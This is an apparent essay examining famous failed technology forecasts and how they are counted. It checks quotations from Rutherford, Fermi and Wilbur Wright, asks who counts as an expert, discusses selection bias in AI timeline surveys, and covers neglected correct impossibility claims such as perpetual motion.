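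Finding a quotation in a second book should add to a reader's confidence that it is genuine only if the second compiler would probably have left out a false one. Suppose the first book contains 80 genuine quotations and 20 false ones. If the second compiler looks up the original of each and keeps all 80 genuine quotations but only two false ones, then 80 of the 82 quotations that appear in both books are genuine, or about 98 percent. If the second compiler copies all 100 without checking, the share stays at 80 percent.

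Source notes sometimes reveal copying, as they did to Sass. When there are no notes, shared mistakes are a clue. Duell's title was commissioner, but Morgan and Langford called the man in their story "the director". Richard Lesher of the US Chamber of Commerce did the same in a 1976 newspaper column, which Barry Popik found. The column also has almost the same sentence about McKinley as Morgan and Langford's story. Writers who had each worked from official records would probably not both have got the title wrong. Either Morgan and Langford copied the column, or they and Lesher took the story from an older source.

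Careful writers can share a source too. In *Failures in technology forecasting?*, Michael Aird notes that Ord, Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Stuart Russell all make similar points with the same few cases. He guesses that they influenced one another or drew on a common source. Ord also mentions a "staggering" list of eminent scientists who thought heavier-than-air flight was impossible or decades away, but he gives no examples. Yudkowsky links to a list that has no sources. Aird searched for the first and last quotations on it. The first seemed authentic, but for the last he found only other pages that used it for inspiration, also without a source. Two quotations are too few to estimate how much of the list is false, but they show that anyone counting its entries should check them first.

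Sometimes a quotation is probably genuine, but people dispute what it referred to. Many lists quote Ken Olsen, who founded the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation, as saying in 1977 that there was no reason for any individual to have a computer at home. Olsen later said he had meant a central computer that would run the house, not a personal computer. His explanation is plausible, but he had the most to gain from it and gave it after events had made the remark look foolish. Without a full record of the talk, the fairest course is to mark the entry as unresolved.

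### Rutherford's "moonshine"

Rutherford's dismissal of atomic power is clearly genuine. He made it in a speech at a meeting of the British Association for the Advancement of Science on September 11, 1933, and *The Times* reported the speech the next day. *Advent calendar #23* (2011), a post on the physics blog Backreaction, reprints the passage.

The surrounding text changes the meaning of Rutherford's "moonshine" remark. He was discussing experiments that broke up atoms by firing protons at them from a new accelerator. A single collision could release far more energy than the proton carried, he said, but "on the average we could not expect to obtain energy in this way". Backreaction considers the remark perfectly reasonable in context, and compares the method to running an engine on antimatter made at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. According to Invention & Technology's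 *The Atom Bomb Part 1*, Rutherford also limited his claim to the methods and knowledge of the time. The journal *Nature* left these limits out of its best-known sentence about the speech, reporting only a warning that hopes of power from atomic transmutation were "the merest moonshine".

This defence applies only to the speech. The editors of Szilard's memoirs cite a 1939 biography in which Rutherford says that physicists cannot control atomic energy for any commercial purpose, and adds, "I believe we are not likely ever to be able to do so." This is a slightly hedged claim of impossibility, and it isn't limited to proton beams. The famous quotation therefore overstates what he said in the speech but fairly reflects his public position.

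It is harder to establish whether he believed it. The historian John Jenkin argued in 2011 that Rutherford knew neutrons might make atomic energy usable, and that his denials were "a quite deliberate policy to disguise and postpone" a terrible weapon. Science News' *Atomic Anatomy* describes him as afraid that people might release this energy before they had learned to live in peace. That fear would give him a motive to hide his view, but it doesn't prove that he did. Only private evidence, such as letters or colleagues' recollections, could show whether he believed his denials, because he would have said the same things in public either way.

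Ord mentions Jenkin's theory in a footnote and says it makes no difference to his argument, because either way the public could not trust what a leading authority confidently asserted. Aird only partly agrees. He thinks that if Rutherford was hiding a danger, the case is a warning about experts who have a reason to conceal something, and weaker evidence about experts who are saying what they think. That seems right, although an expert on a dangerous technology may well have such a reason.

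### Whether the denial changed the outcome

Rutherford's remark also influenced Szilard. In *Reminiscences* (Szilard, 1968), a memoir his editors transcribed from tape recordings, he recalls reading about the speech in a newspaper and thinking it over as he walked around London. As he crossed the road at Southampton Row, it occurred to him that some element might absorb one neutron and give off two. A large enough mass of such an element could sustain a reaction by itself.

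Ord's main text says that Szilard had the idea the morning after Rutherford's speech, but he adds in a footnote that the exact timing is disputed and that Rutherford's pessimism had annoyed Szilard into looking for a way to do what was supposedly impossible. Aird found the failure less surprising for this reason, since the speech had partly prompted the idea and the timing was therefore not just a coincidence.

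One commenter on Aird's post replied that this supports Ord and Yudkowsky's case. Rutherford could hardly have expected his dismissal to lead to the discovery, the commenter argued, so the episode shows how unpredictable technology is. And if denials regularly provoked what they denied, experts' forecasts would be even more dangerous to rely on than Ord suggests. Aird accepted that his point might be weaker than he had thought. He also recalled an example from Yudkowsky's essay, in which people at a conference had to name something that AI would not soon be able to do, knowing that Demis Hassabis, the head of the AI company DeepMind, was in the room and might have the company do it.

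The later history suggests that both sides overstate the connection. Szilard's first candidate was beryllium, which looked suitable only because a published figure for the mass of helium was wrong. By December 1938 he had given up on the idea and written to the British Admiralty to withdraw his patent. The discovery in Germany by Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann that uranium atoms split revived the idea, and Fermi then thought of a chain reaction independently. Rutherford's speech seems to have affected when Szilard had the idea, but it is much less clear that it affected when anyone built a reactor.

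An eminent scientist's denial can also appear correct because it kept money and people away from an idea that would have worked. Asking whether a forecast changed the outcome can therefore uncover hidden errors as well as excuses for known ones. None of the physicists Szilard approached in the 1930s showed any enthusiasm, and one of them, Patrick Blackett, told him he would have no luck with "such fantastic ideas in England", but there is no evidence that Rutherford was the cause.

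### Fermi's ten percent

*When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, from If Anyone Builds It, says that Fermi first responded "Nuts!" to the idea of a chain reaction. He spoke of a "remote possibility" and gave the figure of ten percent only when Rabi pressed him to explain. An entry that quoted only "Nuts!" would therefore omit the probability Fermi had in mind. The story comes from tapes that Szilard recorded some twenty years later, after Fermi had died, so it relies on Szilard's memory of a disagreement in which he turned out to be right.

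An event with a ten percent chance should happen about one time in ten. Aird therefore suggests that this may have been that one time, and that Fermi may have been well calibrated, meaning that his stated probabilities matched how often things happened. One case can't show whether he was, because someone who gave ten percent to each of 20 ideas should expect about two to work, and a compiler would quote only those two.

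Fermi had grounds for uncertainty because nobody had yet measured how many neutrons, if any, uranium gives off when it splits. He later explained that a slightly higher or lower number "might have made all the difference between possibility and impossibility". Experiments at Columbia University detected the neutrons within a few weeks of his estimate.

Fermi also gave no date. Ord contrasts the "remote possibility" of 1939 with the working reactor four years later, which makes it sound as though Fermi had expected a long wait. In the conversation as Szilard remembered it, Fermi was estimating the chance that a chain reaction could be made at all. Such an estimate can be too low, but the reactor's arrival soon afterwards does not make it more wrong.

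Aird's commenters disagreed about how much the number matters. One said that learning of the ten percent figure changed how he saw the episode. If everyone knew that scientists meant ten percent by such language, he wrote, dismissals of the risks of AI would sound very different. He gave the example of the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who compared worrying about AI safety to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Another thought the number was irrelevant. Fermi had considered a chain reaction unlikely only a few years before he built one, so he lacked most of the information needed to judge the question. On this view, the case shows that forecasting new technology is hard, whether he said ten percent or a thousandth of one percent.

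It does show that, but the number still matters for judging Fermi. If he had put the chance at one in 100,000, the event would have been strong evidence that he didn't know what he was talking about. The number matters even more for deciding what to do, which was Rabi's point.

The best reply to Aird came from a commenter, who argued that a wrong forecast and a right one expressed so badly that it misleads people differ very little in practice. If scientists who privately believe there is a ten percent chance keep saying "remote", the public cannot tell from their statements whether a technology is close. Aird largely agreed, but added that poor communication, unlike poor judgement, can be remedied by asking for a number. Rabi got one from Fermi with a single question. Aird conceded that experts often have reasons to avoid giving a number, especially about AI, and a bad estimate may do more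 harm if it includes a precise figure.

### Wright's fifty years

The evidence for Wilbur Wright's famous 1901 forecast that people would not fly for fifty years is his own account from seven years later, which is weaker than a record made at the time. In a speech in Paris on November 5, 1908, when he accepted a gold medal from the Aéro-Club de France, he said that he had made the forecast to his brother Orville.

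Aird suggests several reasons why Wright's remark might not have been a real forecast. Wright may have made up the story to make the achievement sound more remarkable, his memory may have changed over seven years, or he may have said it once in frustration without meaning it as an estimate. Even a sincere remark would have been a private comment during years of work on the problem, so it would reveal little about how far to trust experts' public forecasts.

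The rest of the speech fits the idea that he was polishing a story. Wright had just said that ten years earlier even the strongest believers in flight had become doubtful. According to Great Aviation Quotes' *Predictions*, he followed the anecdote by joking that the shock of being so wrong had made him give up predicting. He seems to have usually been more hopeful. In a letter of May 1900, reproduced in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Wilbur Wright*, he described himself as "afflicted with the belief that flight is possible to man", and expected to lose money and perhaps his life because of it. He could have believed this and still thought flight was fifty years away, but if he had really expected to wait until 1951, he would have had little reason to keep building gliders.

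A commenter objected that everything in Ord's and Yudkowsky's accounts had turned out to be accurate, and that Aird had only speculated about other possible meanings. The objection is reasonable because no document contradicts Wright. How much the doubts matter depends on how the story is used. It is a poor example of a failed expert forecast, because the public did not hear it in 1901. Yudkowsky uses it mainly to argue that success can feel decades away to the people who are about to achieve it, and a moment of private despair supports that argument well if it happened.

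Yudkowsky also points out that most people learned that atomic weapons existed from the headlines about Hiroshima. Their surprise does not show that a forecast failed, because they may never have made one. The work was secret, and even Harry Truman did not know about it as vice-president. Aird could find no clear evidence on whether outsiders had thought such weapons impossible or distant, or had never considered them.

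### How many excuses to allow

A persistent checker can find something wrong with almost any entry. A commenter on *Failures in technology forecasting?* doubted that these cases had worse flaws than the average expert prediction of the twentieth century, and wrote that there were "too many degrees of freedom" in deciding which flaws to count as serious. Aird thought this was a good point. He had meant only to show that the cases were less clear than they looked, and still regarded them as some evidence.

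Recording what the public heard separately from what the expert believed can help limit the excuses. Rutherford's denial should count as a failure in a study of whether experts' public statements are reliable, even if Jenkin is right about Rutherford's motives. If the study is instead about how well physicists judged the prospects of atomic power, it should treat Rutherford's case as undecided and score Fermi on his figure of ten percent rather than on the word "remote". Duell's sentence should be left out of both studies.

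The other safeguard is to fix the standard in advance and apply it to successful predictions as well. In 1913 H. G. Wells wrote *The World Set Free*, a novel in which scientists discover artificial radioactivity in 1933 and atomic bombs later destroy the world's major cities. Szilard read it in 1932 and recalled that at the time he "didn't regard it as anything but fiction", though he was struck afterwards by how much of it had come true. A checker who excuses Rutherford because he may not have meant what he said must also ask whether Wells meant the novel as a forecast before listing it as a correct one.

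## Deciding who counts as an expert

A failed forecast is evidence about experts only if an expert made it. Compilers rarely define "expert", and its meaning tends to shift once the outcome is known. Writers apply the word to any prominent person who was wrong and reclassify the people who were right as outsiders.

Suppose 20 engineers gave an opinion on a new machine, and 12 of them, or 60 percent, wrongly said it would never work. If a later writer leaves out six of the eight who were right, because they now look like rebels, 12 of the remaining 14 were wrong, or 86 percent. If the writer then adds six politicians and businessmen who also dismissed the machine, the error rate rises to 18 out of 20, or 90 percent, even though every quotation could be accurate.

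The samples that Navasky sent out for *The Experts Speak*, which Nader reprinted, include several speakers whose expertise is doubtful or who had equally qualified opponents. Decca turned down the Beatles in 1962 because it thought guitar groups were on the way out. Picking pop groups was Decca's business, so whoever made that decision could fairly be called an expert. But so could George Martin, who ran EMI's Parlophone label and signed the group the same year. Other labels had also turned the group down, so most of the profession may have been wrong, but a list that prints only Decca's refusal omits Martin's opposing judgment.

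Lists of failed predictions quote Franklin Roosevelt, as assistant secretary of the navy in 1922, doubting that aircraft could sink a fleet in battle. He was a lawyer by training and had left that post in 1920. Billy Mitchell, who believed aircraft could do it, was assistant chief of the Army Air Service. In 1921 his airmen sank a captured German battleship with bombs, although it was at anchor with no crew to shoot back. People remember Mitchell as a rebel because the army court-martialled him in 1925, but he held a senior post when he ran the bombing tests.

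Other entries quote scientists speaking outside their field. The list describes Erasmus Wilson, who expected electric light to disappear, as an Oxford professor, but he was probably the London surgeon of that name, who specialised in skin diseases. Richard Woolley, who called space travel "utter bilge" in 1956, was Astronomer Royal, not a rocket engineer. According to Time, he also doubted that anyone would pay for space travel, which is a question about government budgets. The American and Soviet governments had both announced satellite programmes the year before.

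### Four possible tests

Most lists use eminence as the test of expertise, and it has some merit. Scientists usually become eminent by being right about difficult things, and prizes and fellowships have dates, so anyone can check who held them when. It is less clear that eminence improves forecasts. For *Predicting Experimental Results*, DellaVigna and Pope asked 208 academic experts to forecast how well 15 ways of motivating people would work in an experiment. Slate Star Codex's *SSC Journal Club* reports that prestigious academics in the study did no better than less prestigious ones, and possibly slightly worse.

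In the same study, the experts' average forecast had a correlation of 0.77 with the results, but 96 percent of the individual forecasters did worse than that average. A group can therefore know a good deal even if most of its members would look unreliable when quoted one at a time. This is a reason for caution about any single quotation, since people who compile lists of failures quote individuals and then draw conclusions about the group.

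Defining experts by the office they held picks out the people whose opinions had consequences. If the head of a navy's engineering bureau thinks aircraft are useless, the navy may not buy any, whatever the physicists believe. This test therefore suits studies of how institutions respond to new technology. It is a weaker guide to knowledge, since people can be promoted for reasons other than being right. Nader complains that experts in Washington rise with the interest group they defend, even when they are repeatedly wrong. His example is Ernest Fitzgerald, a Pentagon cost analyst who lost his job after correctly warning that the C-5A transport plane would run over budget.

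Working on the exact problem is the best evidence of relevant knowledge. People who work on it know which experiments have failed and why, and they may know of unpublished results. But they also hope to succeed, and their careers are tied to success. It can also be hard to say what the exact problem is. A specialist in speech recognition, for instance, works on AI but may never have thought about how to build a machine with general intelligence.

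The most direct way to decide whose forecast to trust is to check how accurate their past forecasts were. This requires a scored record of those forecasts, including the misses, and such records hardly existed before the late twentieth century. Forecasting tournaments now produce them. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) drew its superforecasters mainly from the most accurate 2 percent of entrants in a tournament funded by American intelligence agencies. However, someone who forecasts elections and wars well may not forecast engineering well.

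### Powered flight, scored four ways

Whether an episode counts as an expert failure can depend on the test used to decide who is an expert. Suppose someone had asked in December 1901, two years before the Wright brothers' first powered flight, whether a heavier-than-air machine would ever carry a person.

Eminent scientists disagreed about flight. Kelvin had declined to join Britain's Aeronautical Society in 1896, writing that he had no faith in any aerial navigation except ballooning, and Newcomb was publishing his argument about wings and weight. But Samuel Langley, an astronomer as distinguished as Newcomb, had flown unmanned steam-powered models over the Potomac in 1896 and was building a full-sized machine. Langley also counts as an expert if the test is the office a person holds, because he was secretary of the Smithsonian Institution. So does George Melville, engineer-in-chief of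 the US Navy, who dismissed confident prophecies of flight in a magazine article that same month.

The people working on flight included Langley, the inventor Hiram Maxim, the Wright brothers, and Octave Chanute, a civil engineer who had published a survey of flying machines in 1894. Wilbur Wright lectured on the brothers' glider experiments to the Western Society of Engineers in September 1901, at Chanute's invitation. A search that month for people doing serious work on flight would have found him. Popular accounts still often present the brothers as bicycle mechanics who confounded the experts.

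| Test, applied in December 1901 | Who passes | Their view | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific eminence | Kelvin, Newcomb, Langley | Two against, one for | Mostly wrong |
| Public office | Melville, Langley | Divided | Divided |
| Work on the exact problem | Chanute, Langley, Maxim, the Wrights | Flight was possible | Right |
| Past forecasting accuracy | Nobody with a scored record | Unknown | No verdict |

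The claim that "the experts said flight was impossible" is roughly true of famous physicists and astronomers but false of the engineers who had studied the subject. The table has only a few names in each row, all of them people historians have had reason to remember. A proper count would include every member of the aeronautical societies and the many inventors whose machines never left the ground.

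The specialists also look better in 1901 than they would have earlier. In 1843 William Henson was seeking investors for a steam-driven airliner, and British enthusiasts founded the Aeronautical Society in 1866, 37 years before anyone flew under power. Someone who trusted the specialists throughout would have been right that people could fly, but might have lost a great deal of money by expecting it too soon. Even in 1901 the specialists were not equally confident about when flight would come, if Wilbur's remark to his brother about fifty years is authentic.

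### Specialists and optimism

Few people spend years on a machine they expect to fail. Those who work on a technology are therefore partly selected for optimism about it, and would have been more hopeful than average even before learning anything about it.

AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, examined this problem in 2015. Its page *Selection bias from optimistic experts* treats a forecast as the result of both knowledge and other influences, such as general optimism. Optimists about AI are more likely to become AI researchers, and researchers who think human-level AI is close are more likely to specialise in artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI researchers should therefore forecast earlier dates than randomly chosen people who had learned the same facts.

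In the MIRI dataset, a collection of public predictions named after the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the median AGI researcher expected human-level AI about two decades sooner than the median AI researcher outside that specialty. According to AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions*, the gap was about five years between the most optimistic members of each group and at least sixty between the least optimistic. The sample was small, with 13 statements since 2000 from AGI researchers and 16 from other AI researchers.

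AI Impacts adds that real knowledge could explain the gap. AGI researchers may have expected earlier dates because they understood the problem better, just as Chanute understood flight better than Kelvin did. Wishful thinking could also produce a gap without any selection. The two-decade gap is therefore best read as a rough upper limit on selection bias.

If selection did cause the whole gap, the smaller group's average forecast would be further off. For example, the ten most optimistic of 100 equally informed researchers might go into AGI and expect success 20 years earlier, on average, than the other 90. Measured against the average for all 100, the ten would be 18 years too early and the 90 two years too late. A collection of published predictions would then give too early a date if the ten published more than their share, as AGI researchers probably do. About 80 percent of the surveys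 that AI Impacts had recorded were aimed at AI or AGI researchers, and around half of those at AGI researchers specifically.

Surveys that put the same question to several groups have found smaller differences. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports when people surveyed in 2012 and 2013 expected machines to be able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median date for a 50 percent chance was 2040 among people who had attended AGI conferences and 2050 among the hundred most-cited AI authors. Of those invited, 65 percent of the conference-goers but only 29 percent of the most-cited authors replied, so the respondents may not be typical of either group. The groups disagreed more about the chance that machines would greatly surpass humans within 30 years of reaching that level, which the conference-goers put at 90 percent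 and the most-cited authors at 50 percent.

A broader definition of expert reduces selection within AI, though everyone in the sample has still chosen to work on AI. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people in 2023 who had recently published at one of six leading venues. The combined forecast gave a 50 percent chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, compared with 2060 in a similar survey the year before. When the researchers asked about automating every occupation instead of every task, the date was 2116. That difference of about 70 years came from wording and context within a single population and is far larger than the gap between AGI researchers and their colleagues. Public predictions made in people's own words, like those in the MIRI dataset, could easily differ by two decades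 for the same reason.

Murphy and colleagues recruited 339 experts and compared computer scientists, economists, people in the AI industry and policy specialists. The groups differed little, and the differences were rarely statistically significant, but most groups had only about 60 members, too few to detect a modest gap. The experts differed more clearly from the heads of leading AI companies, who expected human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029, dates that most of the panel rejected as too early. In a later round, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert expected AGI in 2050 if it came this century, close to the superforecasters' 2047.

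Optimism about dates is also different from optimism about benefits. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026) found that 33 percent of AI practitioners had a favourable view of AI's long-term impact, compared with 10 percent of the public. In an earlier Pew Research Center survey, the figures were 56 percent of experts and 17 percent of the public. Insiders were more hopeful than the public in both surveys, but a majority of "AI experts" were favourable only in the Pew survey.

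We can tell bias from knowledge by waiting to see whose forecasts were closer. On at least one question, the more optimistic group has done better. In 2025 the median expert on Murphy and colleagues' panel predicted that AI would score 75 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by 2030. The median member of the public predicted 50 percent. Benjamin Todd (October 2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that models had reached 94 percent by September 2026. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* similarly argues for listening to company insiders, who have been among the most accurate about recent progress, though too optimistic. So it would be a mistake to subtract a fixed number of years from every specialist's forecast. It is safer to survey a wider group as well and report the two sets of forecasts separately.

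### The dissenter who was right

Stories about failed experts usually have a hero who saw what the experts missed. Compilers choose the hero by outcome too, and one correct prediction against the consensus is weak evidence of good judgement.

Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang tested this in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (2010), using a formal model, two laboratory experiments and the *Wall Street Journal*'s survey of economic forecasters. According to Keohane's *That guy who called the big one?* (2011), about 50 economists in the survey forecast measures such as inflation and unemployment, and Denrell and Fang used the forecasts from July 2002 to July 2005. They counted an outcome as extreme if it was at least 20 percent above or below the average forecast. For example, if the average forecast for inflation was 2 percent, a rate of 2.4 percent or higher, or 1.6 percent or lower, was extreme.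 They then compared each economist's success at predicting extreme outcomes with that economist's overall accuracy.

The economists who were better at predicting extreme outcomes were less accurate overall. Denrell (2013), in *“Experts” Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky*, reports that the analyst with the most correct extreme predictions, six, had an average forecast error of 41.5 percent, compared with 17.4 percent for the other experts. Another forecaster, Sung Won Sohn, ranked first for 2005 after correctly predicting high inflation. He had raised his forecast after visiting a company that could not keep up with demand for its $250 jeans. In the two previous rankings, he had placed 43rd and 49th out of 55.

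NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball* explains that extreme outcomes are rare, so a forecaster who weighs all the evidence will seldom predict one. Someone who overreacts to a single sign will predict extreme outcomes often and will sometimes be right.

Daily Speculations, an investment blog, objects that the study covers only three years and that its main correlation, 0.53 between calling extremes and average error, arises partly by construction. Both points are fair. An economist who often strays far from the average forecast will almost inevitably miss badly in ordinary periods. We therefore learn less about economists from the result, but it is still a good reason not to hire one because of a single famous call.

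In *Forecaster's Dilemma*, Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) show the arithmetic with a simulation, which avoids the problem of a short record. They generated 10,000 outcomes, each partly predictable and partly random. One imaginary forecaster knew the predictable part and reported it exactly. Another, the "extremist", also knew it but added 2.5 to every forecast, a large amount given that the outcomes had a standard deviation of 1.

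| | Average error, all outcomes | Average error, highest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible forecaster | 0.64 | 1.35 |
| Extremist | 2.51 | 1.16 |

The extremist's average error was about four times as large over all the outcomes, but the extremist did slightly better among the highest 5 percent. People who check forecasts only after something astonishing has happened see only those highest outcomes, as do readers of a list of inventions that people wrongly dismissed. Denrell makes the same point about those who doubted Elvis and the Beatles. He thinks the doubters' predictions were "likely sensible" given the information available, and that a confident prediction of record-breaking success would have been correct but unfounded.

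The comparison works less well when the dissenter is an inventor. Sohn had a hunch about jeans, but by the end of 1901 the Wrights had flown gliders and tested wing shapes in a wind tunnel. Dissenters who have taken their own measurements deserve more credit than those with only a bold opinion, and anyone could have asked to see those measurements before the outcome was known.

### Fame

Fame affects which experts get quoted. In The Jerusalem Post's *The problem with punditry*, Tetlock says famous pundits might be the most accurate if the media drop those who keep getting things wrong, or less accurate if the media prefer people who cater to popular prejudices. He tested this by scoring the forecasts of 284 experts over about 20 years. The Journal of Accountancy puts the number of forecasts at 82,361.

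According to CNN Money's *Ditch the 'Experts'* (2006), fame was the one consistent difference Tetlock found between better and worse forecasters, and the more famous experts did worse. More confident experts were also less reliable. Tetlock suggests that everyone involved has a reason to carry on, since audiences like confident experts, the media want audiences, and experts profit from appearing.

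If this holds for the people on the lists, the compilers have drawn on the less accurate members of each profession, and the typical expert is more accurate than the lists imply. But the finding may not apply to scientists. Tetlock's experts mostly forecast politics and economics, and he measured fame by media attention. Rutherford was famous for his physics, and that kind of fame is closer to academic prestige, which made little difference in DellaVigna and Pope's study.

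### A test for the day of the forecast

The remedy is to choose the experts by a test that somebody could have applied on the day of the forecast, such as whether a person published on heavier-than-air flight in an engineering journal between 1896 and 1901. Choosing "the visionaries of flight" fails this requirement, because in 1901 nobody knew which enthusiasts would turn out to be visionaries. The test also should not depend on what the person predicted. Everyone who meets it counts, including those who were right, those who were dull and those whose opinions nobody can now find.

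Murphy and colleagues chose their panel using criteria set before the outcomes were known, such as citations, conference papers and work on leading AI models. Panellists could recommend other people, but anyone recommended still had to fit an existing category or have a minimum number of academic citations. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) compares economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, accurate forecasters and the public as separate groups, so readers can decide which ones to call experts.

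For old predictions, the test of expertise has to be based on records of the time, and the results will sometimes be awkward. If the test is holding naval office, Roosevelt counts as an expert until August 1920 but not in 1922, regardless of what later happened to battleships.

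## Counting the impossibility claims that proved right

On November 5, 1982, three senior examiners at the United States patent office upheld the rejection of a motor that, according to its inventor, Joseph Newman, put out more energy than it took in. "Such a machine is impossible", they wrote, in a passage reproduced in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Newman v. Quigg* (1988). The examiners have been right ever since, but nothing has happened to make anyone bring up their claim. When such a claim proves wrong, the date the thing first worked gives people an occasion to recall it.

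The failed project is usually forgotten too. The inventor runs out of money, the prototype goes for scrap, and nobody writes the project's history. To recover the claim that it was impossible, a researcher has to find the project and then find out who doubted it. The best places to look are institutions that had to put their refusals in writing, such as academies and patent offices.

### How far failure goes unreported

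People undercount many kinds of failure, not only failed inventions. *The Failure Gap* (Eskreis-Winkler et al., 2026) reports that people underestimate how often things go wrong in more than 30 areas of life. About 3,000 people took part, according to *New psychology research shows people consistently underestimate how often things go wrong* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2026). They estimated the rates of events such as crimes, break-ups and product returns, and the researchers compared their answers with official statistics. The researchers also asked some questions about success, to check that people weren't simply bad at estimating.

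The investment writer Barry Ritholtz gives the averages in a post also called *The Failure Gap*. Participants estimated a failure rate of about 41 percent, when the true rate was about 61 percent. They even thought teams in the National Hockey League lose 44 percent of their games, although every game has one winner and one loser.

The researchers think people underestimate failure rates because they hear about too few failures. They searched about 2.4 million news articles, as well as social media and online reviews, and found that failures appeared less often than they occur. They also had people read glowing Amazon reviews of the painkiller Advil. These readers estimated that 7 percent of users get no relief, instead of 30 percent, when the true figure was about 52 percent. Estimates came closer to the real failure rate when people read material that matched it.

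By these averages, a sceptic who predicted failure in every case would have been right 61 percent of the time but would have seemed right to participants 41 percent of the time. The 61 percent depends on which areas the researchers chose, so it isn't a general failure rate for new ventures. Participants estimated how often failures occurred and did not judge the people who had predicted them.

When experts wrongly say an invention is impossible, people retell the mistake as part of the invention's success, and whole books collect such mistakes. Failed projects are under-reported, which hides only the correct denials and so makes sceptics look worse than they are.

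The press does cover some things that go wrong. Media Cloud's *Does the News Reflect What we die from?* (2025) reports that violent deaths dominate the news while heart disease, cancer and diabetes, which kill far more Americans, get little attention. The University of Warwick's *Research finds that global media distorts coverage of climate disasters* (2026) describes a similar preference for earthquakes and other sudden events. Kara-Yakoubian adds that the failure gap shrank or reversed for sexual misconduct after the #MeToo movement made it easier to talk about. People probably do hear about failures that are dramatic or that others are willing to discuss, but a machine that never starts isn't dramatic, and its inventor has little wish to discuss it.

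### Perpetual motion

The longest record of correct impossibility claims concerns perpetual motion machines, which would do work forever without a supply of energy. The first law of thermodynamics, the conservation of energy, rules out a machine that delivers more energy than it receives. The second law rules out a machine that keeps going by turning heat from its surroundings entirely into work.

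On May 3, 1775, the Royal Academy of Sciences in Paris voted to stop examining proposals for perpetual motion, squaring the circle and trisecting the angle. Jacob (2005), in *Interdire la quadrature du cercle à l’Académie*, shows that squaring the circle prompted the vote. The problem is to construct a square with exactly the same area as a given circle, using only a ruler and compass. La Frainaye, a valet of the Duke of Orléans, had sent in his second attempt, which relied on defining the square root of a number as one eighth of that number. The Academy had received more than 300 papers on the problem since 1686, from about 150 people.

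The Academy gave four main reasons for the ban on circle squaring. James Gregory and Isaac Newton had offered proofs that a closely related construction was impossible. More than 70 years of experience had shown that criticism did not discourage circle squarers. Many people believed a rumour that governments had promised large rewards for a solution, and the Academy hoped that a public refusal would end it. Finally, the Academy said the obsession was ruining families. Jacob thinks it exaggerated this point, since only about ten of the 150 circle squarers behaved unreasonably.

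In its published history for 1775, the Academy argued against perpetual motion on the grounds that a force can only produce an effect equal to its cause, even without friction or air resistance. It added that the search was expensive and had ruined more than one family. BBVA OpenMind's *The perpetual motion machine an impossible dream* attributes the ban to the failure of earlier machines.

The Academy was right about both problems before the evidence was complete. Helmholtz did not set out the conservation of energy until 1847, and Ferdinand Lindemann did not finish the proof that nobody can square the circle until 1882. The circle is an unusual case because no future event can overturn a mathematical proof, so the Academy's denial is permanently confirmed in a way that a denial about machines can't be.

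The ban also left fewer written denials to count, because the Academy no longer had to explain in writing why each new proposal failed. Institutions write fewer denials as they become more confident that an idea is hopeless. Jacob found that the Academy's written denials had begun to decline before the ban. In 1741 it still wrote a report on a circle squarer who wanted his expenses paid, but by 1758 it didn't even record similar letters in its minutes.

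Patent offices have kept better records because they have to examine the applications they receive. American law requires an invention to be useful, which rules out one that cannot work at all. But USPTO's *2107 Guidelines for Examination of Applications for Compliance with the Utility Requirement*, part of the manual that American examiners follow, says that findings that an invention cannot work are rare. Examiners have to explain their scientific reasons, and applicants can reply with evidence. The manual, as quoted by BlueIron IP, says that the office does not ordinarily require a working model except in cases involving perpetual motion. An inventor can therefore prove the office wrong by supplying one. In 1986 the National Bureau of Standards tested Newman's motor and found that its output was less than its input.

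The manual lists several inventions that the courts agreed could not work as claimed, including Newman's motor, a cold fusion process, a method of controlling ageing and a flying machine that flapped. This list has the opposite bias to *The Experts Speak*, since it contains only denials that survived an appeal. The chapter later cites a 1980 case in which a court overruled the office for calling the usefulness of some leukaemia drugs "incredible". The applicant had shown that the drugs acted like a known anticancer drug.

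Inventors still try to patent perpetual motion machines. Spruson & Ferguson's *Perpetual Motion*, by a professional patent searcher, reports that a search for applications filed since January 2015 found just under 8,000 patent families (groups of applications for the same invention), including just over 3,100 with perpetual motion as their main classification. Almost half were Chinese, and electrical devices outnumbered mechanical ones by three to one. Patent offices granted almost 200 a year, about three quarters of them in China, and most of those seem to have been a type of patent that gets little or no examination.

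One of these categories is officially called "Alleged dynamo-electric perpetua mobilia" and covers, for example, a small motor that drives a larger generator, which in turn powers the motor, according to USPTO's *CPC Definition*. Some applications in the perpetual motion categories don't break the laws of physics. TREA's *Alleged perpetua mobilia* includes a 2025 application from Energy Vault, a company that stores energy by lifting weights. A careful count would require reading the applications, so 3,100 is best treated as a rough figure.

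### N-rays

In 1903 René Blondlot, a physicist at the University of Nancy in France, announced a new kind of radiation, which he called N-rays after Nancy. The claim was plausible, since Wilhelm Röntgen had discovered X-rays only eight years earlier. Blondlot detected the rays mostly by eye, as a slight brightening of a spark or of luminous paint in a dark room.

Tel Aviv University's *N Rays* says that dozens of laboratories confirmed the results in 1903 and 1904. According to The Skeptic's *The Blondlot Bombshell*, French teams found that the rays passed through wood and aluminium but not water. Augustin Charpentier, professor of medical physics at Nancy, reported that they came from living and dead bodies and helped people see in the dark. But most researchers who looked for the rays, including many leading physicists outside France, saw nothing.

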